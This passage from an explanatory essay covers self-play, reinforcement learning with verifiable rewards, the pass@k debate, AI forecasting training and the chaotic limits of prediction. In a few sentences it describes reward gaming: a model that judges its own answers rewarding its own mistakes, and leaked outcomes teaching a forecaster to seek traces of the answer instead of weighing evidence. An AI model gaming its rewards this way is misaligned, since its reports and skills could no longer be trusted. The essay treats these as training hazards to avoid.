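A model already trained in reasoning gained much less, about 2 points on average. That model is the better guide to what self-play would add to a strong system. A base model may get many problems wrong that it is able to solve, because it has not yet been trained to work through them carefully, and almost any practice in doing so can help.

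These games are also too simple for a model to keep improving. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always leads to a draw, and mathematicians have worked out the best strategies for Kuhn poker exactly. Once a model plays such games well, it can't learn more by playing stronger versions of itself. Go was difficult enough for AlphaGo Zero to keep improving for 40 days, but nobody would expect that to make it better at algebra. Self-play for language models needs a contest that is as deep as Go and also exercises skills that are useful elsewhere.

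*Absolute Zero* (2025) tries to create one by having a model invent its own problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the correct output. The model then practices three kinds of task: predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. For instance, if a program reverses a list and doubles every number, the model might have to work out that 1, 2, 3 becomes 6, 4, 2.

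The model also earns a reward for inventing good problems. A problem earns nothing if the model always or never solves it. Otherwise, the reward is higher the less often the model solves it. As in an even match of Go, the difficulty rises with the model's ability. A seven-billion-parameter version that had already trained on code gained about 5 points on programming tests and 15 on mathematics tests, using no problems written by people in this stage of its training.

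The model therefore gained more in a subject it hadn't practiced, which is better evidence of transfer than a higher score on more programming puzzles would be. But the base model's mathematics scores were low, so part of the gain may again have come from using abilities it already had. Neither experiment took a model near the level of the best mathematicians or programmers, so we can't tell from them what self-play would do for a system that starts at that level.

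Besides competition, *Absolute Zero* also depends on running code, which gives the right answer even when the model doesn't know it. This lets the model set itself harder and harder problems. A proof checker can play a similar role in mathematics. If the model had to judge its own answers, it could reward itself for a mistake and learn to repeat it.

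## Training on checked answers and on forecasts that have resolved

Outside games, training needs something other than the rules to determine whether an attempt succeeded. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can do this, often by comparing the final answer with the known one. A forecast can be scored against the outcome once it is known. Neither reward depends on human judgment, so training could in principle take a model past the experts it learned from, though researchers disagree about how often it does.

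### Attempt, check, reinforce

Training with a verifier is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and reaches the right answer twice. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, gives each attempt a score of

(r − m) / s,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the average of the eight rewards and s is their standard deviation. Here m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the scores, and the model moves on to other problems.

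The verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument. The method also needs some attempts to succeed. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of failing all eight.

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because one side wins every game, however badly both play. A language model that wrote random words would almost never solve an equation, so it has to start from what it learned from human writing. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this start also limits the model. Most of its attempts resemble what it already knew, and those that stray further are mostly nonsense, which training then discourages.

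### Better in one attempt, worse in many

Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures before and after this kind of training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually moved ahead. The table shows one run with a seven-billion-parameter model, tested on hard mathematics problems it hadn't trained on.

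| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On an easier test, though, the same model was slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts after 150 training steps (97.2% against 96.2%) and fell behind only later.

To see how one column can rise while the other falls, suppose a model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 95% and lowers B to 0.1%. The average for one attempt rises from 26% to about 48%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving B, so the average falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

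Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the trained model solved 19 at least once, all among the 23 that the base model solved. In a group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had not and failed to solve four that it had. They concluded that the training made models more reliable at reasoning they could already do but taught them no new kinds of reasoning.

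Distillation had a different effect. A model of the same size, trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. This method can help small models, but not a system that is already better than every available teacher.

### Were the base models guessing?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one, in which case pass@k would count the problem as solved. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also right. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024.

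Rewarding a model only for correct answers can also improve its reasoning. Suppose half of its attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half reason badly and reach it 20% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.55. Sound attempts average 0.35 above that and unsound ones 0.35 below, so training favors sound reasoning.

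This objection explains part of Yue's result but probably not all of it. Wen and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They checked its reliability by hand, but a model that small may miss errors in hard mathematics. Yue's team read the reasoning themselves on the AIME problems that the base model rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could classify. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

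### Longer training

Another reply was that the training had been too short and too narrow. ProRL, a project with researchers at Nvidia, trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, with adjustments meant to keep it trying new approaches. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the resulting models with up to 16,384 attempts per question.

| Task | Attempts | Original model | ProRL |
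|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph coloring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph coloring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93% | 83% |

On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts. Across all the tests, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model that rarely solves a question may succeed in one batch of attempts and fail in the next. But losses outnumbered gains for all eight trained models that Wu and colleagues examined. ProRL's starting model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1, which may have left less for further training to add.

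Training on worked solutions can avoid these losses. When Wu and colleagues trained one model this way, it solved at least as many problems as before on all six mathematics tests, given 256 attempts at each problem. When they used reinforcement learning on the same training problems instead, the model solved fewer than before on four of the six tests.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that continued training can first shrink and later expand the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a model often uses an adequate method and very rarely an excellent one. Early training strengthens the adequate method because the model hardly ever tries the other. Once the adequate method is almost as common as it can get, occasional successes with the excellent one can begin to make the model use it more.

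The largest published experiment, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), trained a trillion-parameter model and found a different order. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose early and then leveled off, while its score with one attempt kept climbing. After 3,600 steps it solved 89% of AIME 2024 problems on the first try, compared with 72% after 5,200 steps for a model a tenth the size. Tang and colleagues conclude that training first uncovers abilities left dormant by pretraining and then makes them reliable, but can't supply a proof technique that was missing from the pretraining data. They didn't test that last claim directly, and the share may also have leveled off because few test problems were left unsolved.

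### Which problems the training loses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer the most useful explanation of the losses in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance per attempt is probably around one in eight, and it will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't expand what the model can solve, but it does make the model's approaches less varied, which hurts on problems that only an unusual approach would solve.

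Some problems that a seven-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Much of this loss came late in training. On two hard benchmarks, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised the average score with one attempt from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered the score with 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

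Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems with no success in eight attempts. GRPO ignores these, but a fixed penalty for each wrong answer makes the failed approaches less likely and so leaves more room for others. Together with some practice on problems solved once or twice, this gave the following results on AIME 2025:

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 53.3% |
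| After GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| After the modified training | 9.9% | 63.3% |

With 256 attempts, the gain is three problems out of 30, and on three other benchmarks the modified training roughly matched the base model. This is thin evidence that the training expands ability, but it does show that a model can become more reliable without narrowing the range of problems it can solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also found that the problems most at risk are those a model solves only through repeated attempts. Its method protects them by keeping the model close to its original behavior on those problems.

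The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model studied beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised its scores with one attempt and with 32 attempts. When the model had first studied worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning mainly improved its score with one attempt.

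### When reliability becomes a new ability

By late 2026 the disagreement had narrowed but not ended. The pattern Yue reported still appears under standard training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), such training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. However, several experiments have found problems that models could solve only after training. Most of the research has used models far smaller than the leading ones, whose developers haven't published comparable tests.

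The distinction is also less sharp than it looks. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking, training never makes anything possible that wasn't before. In practice, the limit is how many attempts anyone can run. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. It can then prove theorems that were effectively out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

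That assumes the model can put the steps together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models either on single operations on data structures, such as adding an item to a list, or on tasks that chained several operations. Practice on single operations often made models better at them but didn't reliably carry over to the chains. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They argue that such training can extend to unfamiliar combinations in ways that pass@k doesn't reveal. This suggests that developers will have to train a system built from top-human components on whole jobs as well as on the parts.

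### From competition problems to open ones

Training against a verifier has gone furthest in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof adapted AlphaGo Zero's training loop to proofs. A language model suggested steps in Lean, a search explored where they led, and the model then trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of six problems, a silver-medal score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025).

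A year later, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six new problems under exam conditions, writing its proofs in ordinary language without tools. Former medalists graded them for OpenAI. The company's researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and long thinking time, and said very little of the training was specific to the Olympiad. They didn't explain how they rewarded proofs that Lean couldn't check.

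By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Such a benchmark can't show much more, because the people who write its problems already know the answers, and a model could solve every problem without surpassing any specialist in that specialist's own field. Attempts on open problems, such as Erdős's conjectures, are a better test of whether it has.

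On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing power each. If every family answered a different problem, about 9% of the problems led to a result that OpenAI thought worth publishing.

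Some of the claims concern major open problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result when the manuscripts appeared.

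Lean provides the strongest check so far. About 42% of the main results had a formal version soon after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Anyone can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the result is new and worth having. Human readers have to check the other results. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others.

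The panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release hasn't endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and the number of problems attempted, but IBTimes Australia reports that the company withheld the prompts and the model's name.

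If at least the formally checked solutions to open problems hold up, the model has done mathematics that no person had managed. Which stage of training made this possible hardly matters to someone who only wants the theorems. But the solutions don't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because OpenAI hasn't shown how often the same model could solve these problems before reinforcement learning.

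### Scoring a forecast

A proof is right or wrong, but a forecast of 70% is neither. If the event happens, 90% would have looked better, and if it doesn't, 10% would have. Forecasters therefore use a score that rewards honest probabilities over many questions. The most common is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

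Suppose the true probability is q. A forecaster who says p will score (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q, so nobody can do better on average than to state the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, saying 50% gives 0.25 and saying 100% gives 0.30. (The second term is the part that no forecaster can remove.)

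Rewarding the model only for naming the right outcome wouldn't work as well. As with the biased coin, the model would be right most often if it named the likelier outcome every time, so this reward gives it no reason to stay uncertain. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that such training will produce overconfident models. It describes an alternative in which the model picks an outcome at random according to its own probabilities, then gains 1 minus the probability it gave that outcome if it is right, and loses that probability if it is wrong. The model therefore gains little from a confident answer that is right and loses a lot if it is wrong. On average, this pushes the model in the same direction as the Brier score.

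### Learning from past events

Waiting for new events would be slow, so researchers mostly train on old ones:

1. They take a question whose answer is now known, such as whether a central bank cut interest rates in May.
2. They give the model only news published before a cutoff date, such as April 1.
3. The model reasons about the question and states a probability.
4. A program looks up the outcome and calculates the reward, for example the Brier score with a minus sign.
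5. Training makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more likely.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), by Turtel and colleagues, applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this experiment and a related one improved Brier scores by 5 to 10%. That may understate the gain in skill, because some of the error may be irreducible. If a model's score fell from 0.20 to 0.18 and 0.15 of it was irreducible, the model would have removed two-fifths of the reducible error.

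Training for too long can make forecasts worse by pushing them towards 0% or 100%. The Brier score doesn't prevent this when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, because the best-scoring forecast on a memorized question is 0% or 100%, depending on the outcome. The model can then make near-certain forecasts on new questions too. One remedy is to stop training early.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of one model on several scoring rules that reward honest probabilities, then tested them on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a better Brier score than the base model, by a statistically significant margin. All were also better calibrated, meaning that events they called 20% likely, for example, happened closer to 20% of the time.

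The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, but the version trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event doesn't happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% doubles the logarithmic penalty but increases the Brier penalty by only about a fifth.

Better calibration alone would be a modest achievement. If events that a model forecasts at 90% happen only 75% of the time, a simple formula can replace every 90% with 75%, which improves the Brier score without adding any information about the events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for comparing outcome training with such a correction at equal cost. Some evidence suggests that training does more. The version trained on the Brier score was also the best at ranking events that happened above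 those that didn't, and a formula that only rescales forecasts can't change their ranking.

Xu et al. describe a further project that generated tens of thousands of questions automatically from news articles and trained a model with rewards for both accuracy and Brier score. Its developers evaluated the model on a forecasting benchmark, but nobody has tested whether its skill extends to expert tournaments or bets with real money. Xu et al. also describe FutureWorld, a system that forecasts questions that are still open and receives its reward once they resolve.

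### When the answer leaks

Training a model to forecast past events works only if it doesn't have access to the outcomes. A model whose pretraining data run to June 2026 may reproduce the result of an election held that March instead of forecasting it. A search tool can reveal the answer even when it returns only pages dated before the cutoff, because publishers update old articles without changing the date. The order of the results can also reveal it. If a search for possible party leaders, limited to pages dated up to January, ranks an obscure politician first, that may be because she won the job in May.

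Even the choice of questions can leak information about the answers. Suppose that in 2026 researchers collect questions that have already resolved, including whether a minister will resign before 2030. The answer to that question must be yes, because it could not resolve to no until 2030. A model trained on many such questions could learn to answer yes whatever the evidence about the minister.

A leak inflates a model's test scores. In training, it also teaches the model to look for traces of the answer, because that earns more reward than weighing the evidence. Xu et al. recommend testing models on questions that were still unresolved during training. This removes most of the danger, but researchers have to wait for the answers.

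### How much one result can teach

A proof checker can determine within minutes whether a proof is correct. A forecast event takes weeks or years to resolve, and the outcome then reveals little about the forecast's quality. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster will get the worse score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. On average, her Brier score is better by only 0.01. It would take about 340 independent questions like this for her expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

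Real questions aren't independent, either. An unexpected war can cause errors in hundreds of forecasts about oil prices, elections and trade at once. By the same formula that limits the value of extra copies, a thousand forecasts whose errors have a correlation of just 0.01 are worth about 91 independent ones.

More computing power helps less with forecasting than with mathematics. In mathematics, a model can make up new problems, attempt each one thousands of times and have every attempt checked. It can also forecast the same election a thousand times, but every forecast is scored against a single result. New results arrive only as events happen, so a forecast about 2036 can't be rewarded until 2036.

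## Why skill may hit a ceiling in domains that resist prediction

A forecaster who had learned everything past events can teach would still be wrong about some future ones, for at least four reasons that people often confuse. Distinguishing them matters for AI because intelligence, computing power and data each help with some but not others.

| Reason | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | When a particular radioactive atom will decay | Nothing, according to standard quantum theory |
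| Missing information | Whether a minister has privately decided to resign | Finding out |
| Chaos | Whether it will rain in Paris three weeks from today | More precise measurement, with quickly diminishing returns |
| Computational irreducibility | What a complicated program will output after a trillion steps | A faster computer |

In a chaotic system, any tiny difference in the starting state grows exponentially. Nobody can measure that state exactly, so predictions eventually fail even if the system involves no chance. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) lists many sources of small errors, including instruments, numerical calculations, heat and quantum effects. Researchers can reduce some of these but not all. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the example of pinball, where no player, however intelligent, can predict the ball's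 path beyond a few bounces.

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its result. A clock is reducible, because one division shows where its hour hand will be after a million hours. With some programs, however, the only known way to learn what happens at step one million is to go through all the steps before it. A computer can still predict such a process if it simulates the steps faster than they happen. Suppose the robots in a warehouse follow fixed rules and move once a second. A computer that simulates them 1,000 times faster than they move can work out in about 86 seconds where they will be in a day. It fails only if it isn't faster than the robots, or if it starts with the wrong positions or rules. Speed therefore helps in predicting irreducible processes, but it can't supply a missing fact or a more precise measurement.

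### Skill, information and chance in one score

Suppose that, on all the public evidence, a bill has a 70% chance of becoming law. A forecast of 70% then has an expected Brier score of 0.21, the best anyone can achieve from that evidence alone. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22.

Someone with better information can beat 0.21. Suppose the chair of a committee has privately decided whether to support the bill, and outsiders think either decision equally likely. With her support the bill has a 95% chance, and without it 45%, which averages to 70%. A reporter who learns her decision can forecast 95% or 45% accordingly, for an expected score of about 0.148. The score of the person who said 60% therefore has three parts:

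- 0.010 comes from poor judgment.
- 0.0625 comes from not knowing what the chair decided.
- 0.1475 comes from chance, or from facts that even the reporter couldn't discover.

A forecaster's record shows only the total error, not how much came from poor judgment and how much from missing information, so people who disagree about the ceiling can draw opposite conclusions from the same record. The two sources are also hard to separate. If a more careful reader could infer the chair's decision from her past votes, then some of the error that seemed due to missing information was due to a lack of skill.

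More data of the usual kind may not supply a missing fact. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* gives the example of CIA analysts before the Cuban missile crisis, who had gone 38 days without reconnaissance flights over Cuba. They concluded that the Soviets hadn't placed offensive missiles there, partly because the Soviets had never done anything like it.

### What better measurement buys

Under chaos, there is a simple formula for how much better measurement helps. Let e be the error in today's measurement and T the time in which errors double. After t days, the error is e × 2^(t/T). If a forecast is useful until its error reaches E, it stays useful for

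T × log₂(E/e) days.

If errors double every two days, making the initial measurement error a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by about 20 days (2 × log₂(1,000)). Extending it by another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than today's. Heninger and Johnson describe this as logarithmic returns.

In the real atmosphere, each halving of the error may extend a forecast by less than the one before, because small disturbances, such as those inside a thundercloud, grow much faster than large ones. Suppose the first halving adds two days, the next adds one day, the next half a day, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds four days, however many times the error is halved. Removing 90% of the error adds 3.6 days, which leaves only 0.4 days to gain from removing the rest.

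*The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* reports a similar pattern in a physics-based weather model. For 12 real cases, the researchers reduced the uncertainty about the starting conditions from its current level down to a thousandth of that level. They estimate that perfect starting conditions would extend forecasts by four to five days, and that a 90% reduction in uncertainty would provide nearly all of this gain. The estimate assumes the model itself is close enough to perfect.

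### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can usefully forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 study of an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days. They challenged the limit with GraphCast, a neural network trained on weather from 1979 to 2015. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six.

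Their method was to search for better starting conditions:

1. Run GraphCast from the standard estimate of the weather on a past date.
2. Compare its forecast with what happened.
3. Calculate which small changes to the starting conditions would reduce the error, and make them.
4. Repeat this many times, first for a two-day forecast and then for longer ones.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments reduced the squared error at ten days by an average of 86%, and the smallest reduction was 77%. In 61 cases they fitted forecasts over 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard and had statistically detectable skill until day 33.

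Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. A good fit in hindsight can also be misleading. Someone with 1,000 random sequences of ten coin tosses has about a 62% chance of finding one that matches ten real tosses after seeing them, even though nobody could have predicted those tosses. Vonich and Hakim's evidence is stronger than this because their changes to the starting conditions were about as small as ordinary errors in weather measurements, and they adjusted only about 16 numbers for every 1,000 that the longest forecasts had to match.

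If the adjusted starting conditions are closer to the truth, they should also improve other models' forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim tried them in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Much of the improvement in GraphCast apparently came from compensating for that model's flaws.

Vonich and Hakim tested this further in November 2026 in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They kept the starting conditions unchanged and made small changes to GraphCast itself, again using knowledge of what happened. The table gives averages for 36 dates in 2017.

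| What they adjusted | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 79% |
| GraphCast | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| GraphCast, separately for each day of the forecast | 87% |

Changing the model worked about as well as changing the starting conditions, so a good fit can't show which was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Under this rule, the new starting conditions alone reduced one measure of GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the rule, while the reduction in Pangu-Weather's error rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the original adjustments therefore seem to have been real corrections, but Vonich and Hakim are now less sure that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit.

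In their original case, Vonich and Hakim also pointed out that small errors in AI weather models don't show the very rapid growth that is supposed to impose the two-week limit. They suggested that the models might be right, and that small disturbances have little effect on large weather systems.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer a different explanation. They trained 12 networks of the same design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given all the variables at very short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of errors. Those given only the slow variables at longer intervals did not, but they forecast those variables about seven times more accurately. Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version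 that moves forward one hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days, but its errors grow more realistically.

The lack of rapid error growth in AI models is therefore weak evidence about the atmosphere, because it can result from leaving the fast processes out of the training data. The study also gives a reason to distrust confident claims about ceilings. A network can learn the average effect of small disturbances without tracking each one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting weather from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate assumed searching those records for similar weather. AI models use a better method, and they now rival the best physics-based models after training on about 40 years of data.

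### Does long-range strategy reward intelligence?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman apply the limits of weather forecasting to strategy. They accept that AI may become far better than people at many kinds of work, but argue that superior reasoning helps less as plans reach further ahead and involve more people. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple one by a wide margin on near events. Past some horizon, neither can beat a rule of thumb, such as assuming that next year will be an average year.

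Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An engineer's bridge design can be tested before anyone builds it, while a ten-year strategy can't be judged with confidence until the company has tried it. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive supported by AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. The human might follow an AI adviser's suggestion to sell a product at a loss, because the adviser can explain that this will increase market share. The AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it had found a strategy too complicated for people to evaluate, like a chess program's queen sacrifice. They doubt that such strategies work in such an unpredictable world.

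Long plans are also hard to learn from. If a plan is rewarded only at the end, and each decision has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one in 150 plans with 500 decisions will reach the reward. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. Developers have since used it very successfully in mathematics and programming, but mostly on work that a computer can check soon afterward. This fits their distinction between work that can be evaluated on its own and strategies that can't.

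Their main evidence about people, average scores on a cognitive test that Swedish men took for the army, is much weaker. Doctors averaged 7.4, lawyers and judges 6.8, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman infer that leadership depends less on cognitive ability than professional work does. But the average for chief executives rises with company size, from 5.8 at the smallest to 6.7 at the largest, and larger companies presumably require longer plans that involve more people. The averages also reflect who gets each job rather than how much ability helps in doing it.

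Another explanation from AI Impacts is that companies may have to trade intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma, when they choose a leader. A reader of the original essay questioned how it classified the jobs, pointing out that some mathematicians pursue a plan for decades while many executives focus mainly on the next quarter's results.

AI Impacts' more basic criticism is that Barak and Edelman's argument gives reason to expect a smaller gap between people and superintelligent AI, but not one close to zero. It argues that chaos lowers the benefit of additional intelligence, but that reaching the ceiling may still take a lot of skill, because good rules of thumb can be hard to find and use. It adds that people do badly at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

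### Few tasks are like chess

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, make a broader claim. They think that there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks in which human limits are as damaging as they are in chess. They mention three such limits:

- Speed matters a great deal in chess, but most work doesn't require long calculations at high speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a specialized tool and keep control of the overall system.
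- Poor calibration makes people's forecasts less accurate.
- Limited patience makes people less persuasive.

They think calibration and patience matter little, and that in many areas the best people are already close to the limit set by irreducible error. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading others to act against their own interests, but exclude experiments in which changing one's mind has no consequences.

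These are predictions, not measurements of the irreducible error, and they depend heavily on what "meaningfully" means. Suppose events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen only 75% of the time. On those questions, poor calibration raises the forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.15², or 0.0225. That is more than twice the increase from saying 60% instead of 70% in the example of the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it isn't clear how much their predictions should allow for such limits. If an AI won a forecasting tournament only because it was better calibrated, they could call the difference minor even though its owner could profit from the forecasts.

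They also say that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. That may be true, but comparing AI with people who use it shows little about how close human skill is to the ceiling. As they acknowledge, a chess player who works with a chess program can hardly do better than accept all its moves. The pair then plays as well as the program alone, even though the player is nowhere near the ceiling. Researchers have to test people without the AI system they are being compared with to find out how close they are to the ceiling.

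The predictions have the advantage of being testable. *AI is not normal technology* argues that results have already disproved them or soon will.

### Measured limits in social prediction

To measure how predictable human affairs are, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. They had an enormous amount of data on the posts, the people who wrote them and how those people's earlier posts had done. Even so, their best model explained less than half of the variation.

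They then simulated posts spreading through a similar network. Because they had set the rules, they could see how well an ideal forecaster would do. It could make very accurate predictions only if the posts were all about equally contagious and it knew exactly how contagious they were. Small errors in that knowledge made the best possible predictions much worse. An AI that judged a post's appeal better might therefore make somewhat better predictions, but it would need almost perfect judgment to remove most of the uncertainty.

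In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes in individual lives (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The organizers gave them nearly 13,000 variables from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

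The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. They predicted only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables. Since 160 teams had tried many methods, a cleverer algorithm would probably not have done much better with the same data.

This doesn't show that chance mostly governed the children's lives. The survey may have left out important facts, and a few thousand families is a small sample for learning the effects of thousands of variables. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They distinguish error that no algorithm could remove with the available data from error caused by having too few examples to learn from. Surveying more families would reduce only the second kind.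 Better questions might reduce the first, but events after the survey, such as an unexpected death, would remain hard to predict.

Both studies find low accuracy, but neither compares the best people with the best possible forecaster. A ceiling is also easier to estimate for the weather than for politics. Meteorologists can run a good simulation twice from almost identical starting points and see how quickly the results diverge, but nobody has a comparable simulation of an election.

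### Would the argument rule out human planning too?

People can plan decades ahead even if chaos defeats long-range prediction. They take out 30-year mortgages, and governments build railways that take decades to complete, so an argument from chaos must be flawed if it implies that such plans are impossible.

The problem is clearest for predictions about individual people. AI Impacts reports that when neurons behave chaotically, small differences typically grow large in less than a second. A computer copy of a person's brain would then soon stop matching the original, so an AI couldn't reliably find the perfect thing to say by trying thousands of sentences on the copy. But people predict each other's behavior every day, and AI Impacts offers three reasons why this is possible:

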